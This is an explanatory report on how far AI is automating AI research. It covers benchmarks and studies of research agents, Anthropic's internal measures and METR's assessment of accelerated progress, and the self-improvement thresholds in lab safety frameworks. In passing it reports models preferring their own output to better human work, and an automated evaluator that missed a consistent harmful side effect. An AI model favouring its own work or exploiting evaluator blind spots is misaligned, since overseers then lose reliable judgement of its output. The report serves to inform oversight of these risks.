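The best evidence that AI can out-invent experts comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, Retraction Watch reported, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had solved or made progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about one in eleven. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs a computer could check.

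According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, AI also proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. Mathematicians had worked on this conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed since 1859. The proof came via Anthropic's Claude and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It shows that AI can find ideas that the best human specialists have missed, even if it still lacks other abilities.

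Answers are harder to check in AI design than in mathematics. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if it establishes the stated theorem, and usually does so quickly. A model can therefore fail on ten problems out of eleven and still produce hundreds of results. But people had already decided that these problems were worth solving, and a proof checker can't make that judgement. AI researchers have no equivalent checker, and their measurements may miss what matters.

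### Inventing better ways to train a model

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested AI on a problem closer to AI design. AI agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, such as deception, flattery and giving in to "jailbreak" prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a model with about 2 to 7 billion weights. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and shared their results. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and a separate program then scored the trained model.

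The score covered three to five benchmarks for each behaviour. On each benchmark $b$, the program measured how much of the gap to a perfect result the method had closed:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{\text{optimum}_b - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The evaluator then took the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each benchmark, which lowers the score when gains are uneven. With two benchmarks, closing 40% of one gap and 10% of the other gives 20%, while closing 90% of one and none of the other gives zero. The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

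The highest-scoring methods improved all ten behaviours on benchmarks the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues picked for wider testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, they collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had each worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours and covered seven of the ten behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so.

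Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was unequal. The human researchers submitted an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150, so some of its lead could be luck. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero, which a second attempt might have fixed. The study shows that a fast search by AI can beat an expert's first idea, but not that the agents' individual ideas were better.

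The agents' methods were not very varied. For flattery, 98% of them followed the same published approach. When the researchers skipped the literature review in one run, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%, though a single run is weak evidence. As with AIDE², the gains seem to have come mostly from adapting known ideas and testing them many times.

In a smaller study in the same paper, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 correct the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet could write training data but couldn't change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best brought the early version to 65% on an automated test of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. So a model can improve one that is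 more capable than itself, at least when it has a test to work against. But this isn't a step in a recursive process, because better behaviour doesn't make Opus a better AI researcher.

### Do agents change how a model learns?

Chi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI-Bench*, distinguish tuning an existing training method from changing how the model learns. An agent tunes a method when it trains the model for longer or adjusts the size of each training step, but it changes how the model learns when it rewrites the goal the model trains towards or the rule that updates its weights. Later models can inherit this second kind of change, so Chi and colleagues expect it to produce most of any compounding improvement.

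Their benchmark has ten research projects, each with its own training or model-editing method. An agent gets four hours on one chip to improve the code, and can test its ideas as often as it likes on a rough but fast measure. The researchers then run the finished code from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the model on a measure the agent couldn't use. A score of 0.1 means the result is as good as the original method's, and 1 means a perfect result. Between them,

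$$\text{score} = 0.1 + 0.9 \times \frac{q - q_{\text{original}}}{q_{\text{perfect}} - q_{\text{original}}}$$

where $q$ is the quality of the new model. An agent that closes 30% of the gap to perfection therefore scores 0.37.

Chi and colleagues tested six AI systems on every project, using 29 combinations of system and settings. The average score was 0.166, and the best system averaged 0.250. In 124 of the 290 attempts, the score was below 0.1, which meant the agent had made things worse or produced nothing usable. Of the 263 submissions that a language model could classify, 141 changed only how the training ran. The 122 that changed how the model learned scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the rest.

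The low scores are less bad than they sound. On several projects, a perfect score would require predicting the data without error, which no method could do. There is also no human score for comparison, and a good researcher with four hours might not get past 0.2 either. Chi and colleagues point out that the gap between the two kinds of change may be partly due to stronger systems attempting the deeper changes more often.

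The agents changed how the model learned in 8% of submissions at the lowest reasoning setting and 64% at the highest, and their average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Chi and colleagues conclude that extra reasoning mostly makes agents more likely to attempt the changes that raise scores, rather than making those attempts better. If so, part of the agents' weakness is in choosing what to try, and more computing at least partly makes up for it.

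The best submissions also show ingenuity. One project was to find the best way to average 72 versions of an image model. Testing one combination took about 190 seconds, so an agent first built a tool that did it in 0.38 seconds, and then compared five methods. Another project trained a model to solve puzzles by trial and error. Several agents noticed that an old idea, learning from worked solutions, would fit the task. They instead generated puzzles, worked out the best move at every step, and trained the model to copy it, which raised its success rate from 17% to 100%.

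### Research judgement

Judgement is harder to test because there is no equivalent of a proof checker for research plans. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead used agreement with experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

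The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and the worst did so about 41% of the time. Guessing would usually score between 40% and 60% on a test of this size, so only Fable 5 showed any sign of doing better than chance.

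Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. This is some evidence that research judgement is separate from the skills that make a good agent.

However, the 77% applies only to the clearest cases. Before the discussions and filtering, the researchers agreed on just 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. For an ordinary pair of proposals, there may be no reliable human judgement for AI to match. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test can't show whether the ones the researchers preferred would have led to better results.

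Some of the models' errors also seem to come from misunderstanding the task. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. To get 60% overall, it must have been right on only about four of the 18 pairs that answered the same question, which is much worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, though they were instructed not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy on those pairs by 17 percentage points. Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% with more time to reason. The gap may therefore be easier to close than it looks, though 18 pairs is a very small sample.

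An earlier test, *TastyBench*, avoided expert opinion by asking models to predict which papers would gain citations fastest. The models were bad at this too, but its creators suspect that citations are a poor measure of good research.

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. Its October report covered six models and 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged the results by the standards they apply to human work. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. But GPT-6 Astra scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

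In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard for an Epoch employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points ahead, although the two scored about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

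Epoch studies AI and doesn't build it, and with a small set of hand-graded tasks, the graders' own taste can affect the results. But the weaknesses Hong found would be among the most damaging in a self-improving system, because an AI that prefers its own work to something better will keep the worse version whenever it has to judge its own work.

### Does weak judgement stop the cycle?

One reading of these results is that AI can't yet run an improvement cycle by itself because it lacks the judgement to choose what to work on or recognise when it has succeeded. Another is that it doesn't need that judgement, because it can try many approaches and use a good evaluator to select among them.

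A rough calculation shows what poor judgement might cost. Suppose a project succeeds only if the researcher makes five choices in a row correctly, each between two options. A researcher who is right 77% of the time gets through all five in about 27% of projects, and one who is right 60% of the time in about 8%. The weaker judge therefore needs about three and a half times as many attempts. (The TASTE figures measure agreement with experts, not success, so this is only an illustration.)

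Making three and a half times as many attempts hardly matters when each one is short and inexpensive. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid their researchers, and each trial took half an hour on one chip. But training a leading model takes about three months, by Forethought's estimate, and saving on salaries doesn't shorten that. Three and a half times as many training runs would take more than ten months if done one after another, or three and a half times the chips if done at once.

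The best evidence for the second reading is another result from Chen and colleagues. They started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30, and the two groups did about equally well. Having an experienced person pick the starting point seems to make little difference when trials are short and the score is clear.

But people supplied a lot of judgement to both groups. They chose which behaviours to fix, and they inspected examples and model answers by hand before accepting each benchmark. Even so, the evaluator missed a probable side effect. The methods that Chen and colleagues reported lowered the models' scores for following instructions in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, so each method passed. If drops and rises were equally likely, ten independent runs would all show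 drops only about once in a thousand tries. These runs weren't fully independent, but ten drops out of ten still suggest that the harm was real. A person comparing all the runs can see this pattern, but the evaluator checked each method separately.

AI4AI-Bench shows another limit of quick trials. The agents could use the fast measure without restriction, but more than two-fifths of their attempts still ended with a lower score than the original method. More trials don't help if the test rewards the wrong thing. Liu and colleagues also warn that noisy or biased feedback can lead a system to change a part that wasn't causing the problem.

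The second reading fits improvements that people can define in advance and an AI can test within hours. These include faster code, better scaffolds and some kinds of post-training, and they are enough to meet the starting threshold. The first reading is more convincing for the independence threshold, where an AI would have to set its own goals, build its own evaluators and decide which few ideas are worth a large training run. None of these studies tested an AI on all of those tasks, so this conclusion is inferred from weak scores on small tests.

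Experiments could separate the two more clearly. Researchers could give the same training problem to AI agents and human teams, let both revise their ideas, and allow some groups 300 trials and others only three. If poor judgement holds AI back, any lead it has with 300 trials should shrink or disappear with three. Researchers could also state only the aim, leave the agents to build their own benchmarks, and score the results on tests the agents never see. A large fall in performance would mean that the agents had relied heavily on human-made evaluators.

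TASTE does not include the outcomes of its proposals. Carrying out both proposals in every pair would show which was better, and a model that disagreed with the experts might turn out to be right. The 50 proposals are modelled on four-month projects for one or two people, so doing them all would take about 17 to 33 years of researchers' time. AI agents could do it sooner, but then a good proposal might fail because the agent carried it out badly.

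## Measurements from inside AI companies

An AI company is already a self-improving system in the broad sense, because its staff use each model to help build the next. Its internal records can show how much of that work AI does and whether that has sped up progress, which tests of a model in isolation cannot reveal.

Few of these records are public. *When AI Builds AI*, published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Most of the figures people now argue about come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

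### Who writes the code

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. This counts only lines that reached production and that Anthropic could trace to Claude. Some of the remaining code was generated automatically by other programs rather than typed by people.

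The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In October, Infobae cited Anthropic's filing to go public in reporting that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. It also reported from the filing that Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September.

Claude could write a high share of the code without replacing any human work. If engineers typed as much as in 2024 and Claude added seven times that amount, total output would be eight times the 2024 level and Claude's share would be 87.5%. Some engineers do seem to have stopped typing code, and one said they hadn't typed any for about five months. But the value of the extra code depends on whether the company needed it.

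In 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that having AI write 90% of the code would less than double engineers' productivity, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with very little value. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but Anthropic gives this as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done, so it didn't save the company four years on the way to its next model.

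The latest figures are even harder to interpret. If Anthropic counted code the same way both times, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter, but no estimate of its research progress rose nearly as much.

Staff gave a lower figure when Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

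According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a literal fourfold productivity gain would require AI to be as useful as letting every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passed, including the hours they spend thinking and in meetings. Redwood considers that very unlikely.

### The work that Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published a more direct measure of AI's independence, estimating that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents such measurements as a way for the public to see how far AI is building its own next version.

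IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. "Led" here roughly means AL4, where AI does most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise.

Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff did these tasks and how much of the work AI did, and a separate Claude model assigned levels of AI involvement. By August, none of the measured work had reached AL5, but over 90% was at the level of collaboration or higher.

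The grader and the model being graded were therefore both Claude. Epoch AI's staff found that models preferred their own output to better human work, and a similar bias could inflate this estimate. But a constant bias would also inflate the February figure, so it probably can't explain most of the rise.

Even if the AI did that 26% of the work instantly, research would go at most 35% faster by the bottleneck formula, provided nothing else changed. Any larger gain has to come from work that people and Claude do together, where Claude saves time without leading.

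*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. The rise since February makes this conceivable, but the extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to hand over than the first ones, and staff have presumably handed over the easiest tasks first. Even if Claude led every task on Anthropic's list, people could still be deciding which tasks to put on it.

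### What people still do

Anthropic's June account compares Claude with an employee gaining experience. New staff carry out tasks specified by others, more experienced staff work out how to reach a given goal, and the most senior staff decide which problems to work on. Claude can now often do the second kind of work. Another Claude model judged that it succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic still finds large gaps when Claude has to choose the goals.

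In an Anthropic experiment from April, two researchers spent about a week on whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed about 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and what the strong model could do after training on correct answers. A team of Claude agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

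Anthropic also tested research judgement on its staff's real work. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed various models the session up to that point and asked what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It rated the answer from Claude Opus 4.5, a November 2025 model, as better in 51% of cases, and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

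The researchers had chosen badly at these moments. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If one decision in ten were bad and the rest strong, Mythos Preview would have the better idea about 24% of the time. Such a model could be very useful as a second opinion, but it would often make things worse if it replaced the researcher.

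Human review has also become a bottleneck, because Anthropic's staff and models now produce code faster than people can check it. They also have far more ideas than the company can pursue. Claude reviews every proposed code change too, but in a retrospective test, its reviews would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website, claude.ai.

Anthropic argues that progress could keep compounding even if Claude never develops good research judgement. Ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If Claude did that work, people could concentrate on setting directions, which is a "single-digit fraction" of the total.

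This is a good argument for a large speed-up, but a weaker one for continuing acceleration. If setting directions is 5% of the work and people do it no faster than before, the bottleneck formula limits the speed-up to twentyfold. To go beyond that, people would have to spend less time on each decision or let AI take over some of them.

People at the leading companies have also treated helping with research and doing it alone as separate stages. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced goals of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* in May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%. Both were forecasting AI that could do research on its own, though AI was already doing a good deal of the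 research at their companies.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

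METR's main published measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index that puts many benchmarks on one scale. The central estimate was that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
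| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower result when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which could make the later rise look steeper than it was and would weaken the case for a doubling. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would make the wider comparison misleading.

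The estimate also depends on models that outsiders can't use. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

Equal gains on an index of benchmarks, like equal gains in chess ratings, may not reflect equal improvements in ability. AECI also covers mostly well-specified tasks, the kind Claude does best. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it's unclear how far the result applies to messier work.

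### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A company can progress faster by buying more chips or hiring more people. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change at Anthropic. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but thought other factors had probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025.

The 80% is AI's share of the acceleration, not of all progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, the acceleration is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. Without AI's contribution the pace would have been about 1.18, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast. With the lower estimate of 1.4, the same calculation gives about 1.3. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

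Readers can't check why METR settled on 80%, because Anthropic redacted the reasons. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. But even the people who saw all the evidence were uncertain, because much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. The public evidence for a faster pace is therefore stronger than the public evidence that AI caused it.

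Anthropic itself had been more cautious, saying in its August risk report that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). The company was less confident in this assessment than before because its models were reaching the maximum scores on its most concrete tests.

METR had also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but accepted that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but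 considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR had been much less satisfied with Anthropic's evidence six months earlier. In May 2026, METR reviewed a February report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own evaluations.

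In May, METR also criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. Its own November report describes such a case. The later assessment also rests on much better evidence than a small survey, although outsiders can see less than half of the most important part.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

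Cotra reasons that capability grows through both better software and more training compute. If each contributed half of the earlier progress and compute's contribution stays the same, software has to contribute three times as much as before for total progress to double. She uses a range of two to three times, partly because it is uncertain how much of the change comes from AI.

Better software in turn requires both researchers and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter equally, so that

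$$\text{pace of software progress} \propto \sqrt{L \times K}$$

where $L$ is the effective amount of research labour and $K$ is the computing power for experiments. With $K$ on its old path, tripling the pace takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much. Cotra then adds something for the easier ideas that faster research has already used up, and arrives at a speed-up of perhaps ten times. Staff at Anthropic informally report about twelve.

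The agreement between the two figures is weaker evidence than it looks. Cotra stresses that her estimate is very uncertain, and the staff's figure is the kind of self-report METR had criticised in May. A tenfold speed-up is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own index, which found that people still did more than supervise in about three-quarters of the work in August. Both can be right only if Claude was saving people most of their time on tasks it did not lead, or if they had dropped a lot of work that turned out not to matter.

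If Cotra is right, however, ten times the labour already produces only about twice the progress, because experiments and training still need chips. Progress could still accelerate, since labour could keep growing quickly as AI improves. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of compounding progress leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

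### Reasons for doubt

Anthropic gains commercially if investors believe its models are speeding up its research. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the June figures were self-reported and unaudited, and that Anthropic had published them days after filing to go public. *When AI builds itself* also attracted criticism for its tone. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who saw "some marketing" in how Anthropic described recursive self-improvement, along with "a lot of very sincere beliefs".

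Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) extends this suspicion to METR. It says METR has close ties to the industry it monitors and calls METR's assessment "commissioned by Anthropic", which was about to sell shares at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Anthropic also controlled what METR could see and publish, which is a more serious limitation than the free use of Claude.

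Commercial interest doesn't fully explain the speed-ups companies report, because in August Anthropic publicly claimed a smaller one than METR thought its data supported. But a company may have reason to exaggerate in order to impress investors, and reason to understate in order to avoid crossing its own safety thresholds. Only evidence that others can check would show which it had done.

Salvaggio's larger objection concerns the word "self". Much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding came from a training method that rewards a model for answers a computer can verify. He accepts that these gains are real but doesn't think they imply progress at the other things a system would need to improve itself. He cites a technical paper's point that any self-improving system relies on an automatic signal in place of a human judge.

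He also thinks a group of AI agents lacks variety because the agents are copies of the same trained model. Without new information or someone to redirect them, they may keep repeating the same ideas.

His best evidence is a study in which AI agents tackled research questions taken from unpublished papers written by humans. The agents had to design the experiments, run them and interpret the results, and the papers' authors graded the work. The agents were competent at the engineering but did not respond to feedback or abandon approaches that had plainly failed. This fits what Anthropic's staff describe: people provide the ideas, and models implement and test them.

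Salvaggio's objection is strong against a model improving itself alone but much weaker against a laboratory. Anthropic's researchers supply the variety and redirection that he finds missing in the agents, and experiments supply new information. If the "self" is the whole company, it can improve recursively even if none of its models meets his conditions. Unlike Intel's loop, in which chips helped design better chips, the company's loop also speeds up part of the thinking.

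Other commentators took METR's report as a sign that parity was close. Salvaggio quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who predicted in November that AI as good as the best human researchers was "a couple of months away". METR's finding doesn't imply this, because AI can speed up progress by doing most of the routine work very well, even if it still chooses badly what to work on.

### Three thresholds in one laboratory

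Claude contributes to lasting improvements in its successors, so if people count as part of the system, it has passed the threshold for starting to improve itself. It did this with worse research judgement than the people it works for. They choose the problems and decide which results to trust, so Claude can contribute this much without being their equal.

The independence threshold is harder to locate from these figures. No measured work had reached full autonomy by August, which is good evidence that Anthropic's AI had not passed the threshold. But 26% doesn't mean the company was a quarter of the way there, because a supervisor who steps in once a week may be preventing a mistake that would waste a whole training run. Anthropic could test this by giving its agents a copy of the codebase and a fixed amount of computing power for a month, without human help, and comparing their progress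 with that of its staff and agents working together.

METR's estimate is some evidence that AI can speed up research well before it can do the research alone. But the doubling in pace could be a one-time increase or the start of a continuing rise. Three years would bring six years' worth of progress at the old rate if the pace stays doubled, and fourteen years' worth if it doubles again each year. METR has measured only the first year, when both patterns give two years' worth.

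## How safety rules define the threshold

Companies and legislators who want to guard against runaway self-improvement have to decide what to watch for before researchers agree. If an AI has to surpass its makers in general ability before it can start an intelligence explosion, people should get a fairly clear warning, because they will first see it match them at most kinds of work. But if skill at AI research is enough, the explosion could start with a system that is unimpressive at nearly everything else.

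Tests of general ability could miss such a system. Suppose a government scores AI on 20 occupations, with 100 as the human level. An AI that scores 100 at AI research and 20 at each of the other 19 would average 24, so anyone who looked only at the average would think it was far behind people.

A low threshold is safer in one respect, since a system with few talents besides AI research would probably be less able to deceive or overpower people than a general superintelligence. The danger would come mainly from its successors, which might be far more capable and might arrive before anyone had tested them properly. A high threshold gives useful warning only if AI takes a while to go from matching humans to surpassing them.

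Rule-makers can also set the threshold too low. AlphaEvolve passed the starting threshold in 2025, when it cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A rule that treated this as an emergency would apply to a lot of ordinary engineering.

### Where the companies draw the line

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, which lists the abilities the company considers dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. All three frameworks list AI research as one of these abilities. Anthropic includes it because, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), faster AI research could by itself make all the other threats "develop very quickly". This version took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest on 2 December.

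Anthropic's threshold can be met in two ways. The first is that its models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires that

$$v \ge 2 \times \max(v_{\text{expected}}, v_{\text{past}})$$

Here $v$ is the rate of progress that Anthropic observes or expects. $v_{\text{expected}}$ is the rate it would expect if AI contributed little to the research, and $v_{\text{past}}$ is the fastest rate it saw over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. If $v_{\text{past}}$ is 10 points a year and $v_{\text{expected}}$ is 6, $v$ has to reach 20, twice the larger of the two.

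Automation must also plausibly have caused much of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. Anthropic adds that doubling the rate is different from doubling researchers' productivity. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain from computing and better methods together, a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) has two separate levels. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. The framework doesn't specify how much faster. A model reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team that is improving AI, at about the same total cost.

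OpenAI also has two levels, which it set in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. A model is at the High level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer would have in 2024. It is at the Critical level if it is a "superhuman research-scientist" agent, or if OpenAI can use it to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

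| Level | Nearest threshold in the self-improvement cycle |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Past the starting threshold, short of independence |
| OpenAI, Critical (superhuman researcher) | Independence, with some margin |
| OpenAI, Critical (five times the pace) | Acceleration |
| Anthropic, replacing all research staff | Independence |
| Anthropic, doubled pace | Acceleration |
| Google, acceleration level | Acceleration |
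| Google, automation level | Independence |

None of these levels requires general intelligence above the human level. Only OpenAI's mentions superhuman ability, and only at research, as one of two ways to reach that level. All three companies have therefore rejected Good's starting point, at least for deciding when to begin taking precautions.

The match with the acceleration threshold is loose, because progress can speed up without continuing to accelerate. If AI doubled the rate of progress once and the rate then stayed level, Google's acceleration level would probably apply, but Anthropic's would not unless the company had reason to expect a further rise.

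### What happens when a model crosses

OpenAI says it will not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. For self-improvement, it says it will halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

Google requires a safety case before it releases the model or puts it to high-risk uses inside the company, but not for further development. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google also recommends stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. On a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND, it recommends security level 3 for models at the acceleration level and security level 4 for those at the automation level. A thief with enough computing power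 could use a model at the automation level to build much more powerful ones quickly. Google says that the whole industry would have to adopt security level 4 for it to do much good.

Anthropic's planned measures include keeping records of all critical AI development at the company and having AI search them for problems. If a risk report covers a model past the threshold and its public version omits important information, outside reviewers must see the full text, though Anthropic may divide the sections among several of them. Anthropic also recommends that any developer with such a model make a strong case that even governments couldn't misuse its models to cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard if other developers don't.

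Anthropic promises to delay development if necessary when it has a clear lead over every competitor, or when all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures. Neither condition holds in a close race against a careless competitor. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in that case, but this leaves the decision to the company.

The other two frameworks do too. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never explains how a "superhuman" research scientist would differ from today's models, which are already superhuman at some narrow tasks. It also points out that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks but not for self-improvement. METR has since assessed a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI still decides whether a model has crossed the line. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework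 v3.1* similarly criticises Google's reliance on its own judgement.

### What changed in 2026

Anthropic also used to have a lower threshold, for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was getting harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy. The current version has no entry-level threshold, though Anthropic acknowledges in it that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

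The rewrite also reduced what Anthropic commits to do once a model crosses the threshold. Anthropic had previously committed to reducing the risks of its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. This is a real problem for any company acting alone.

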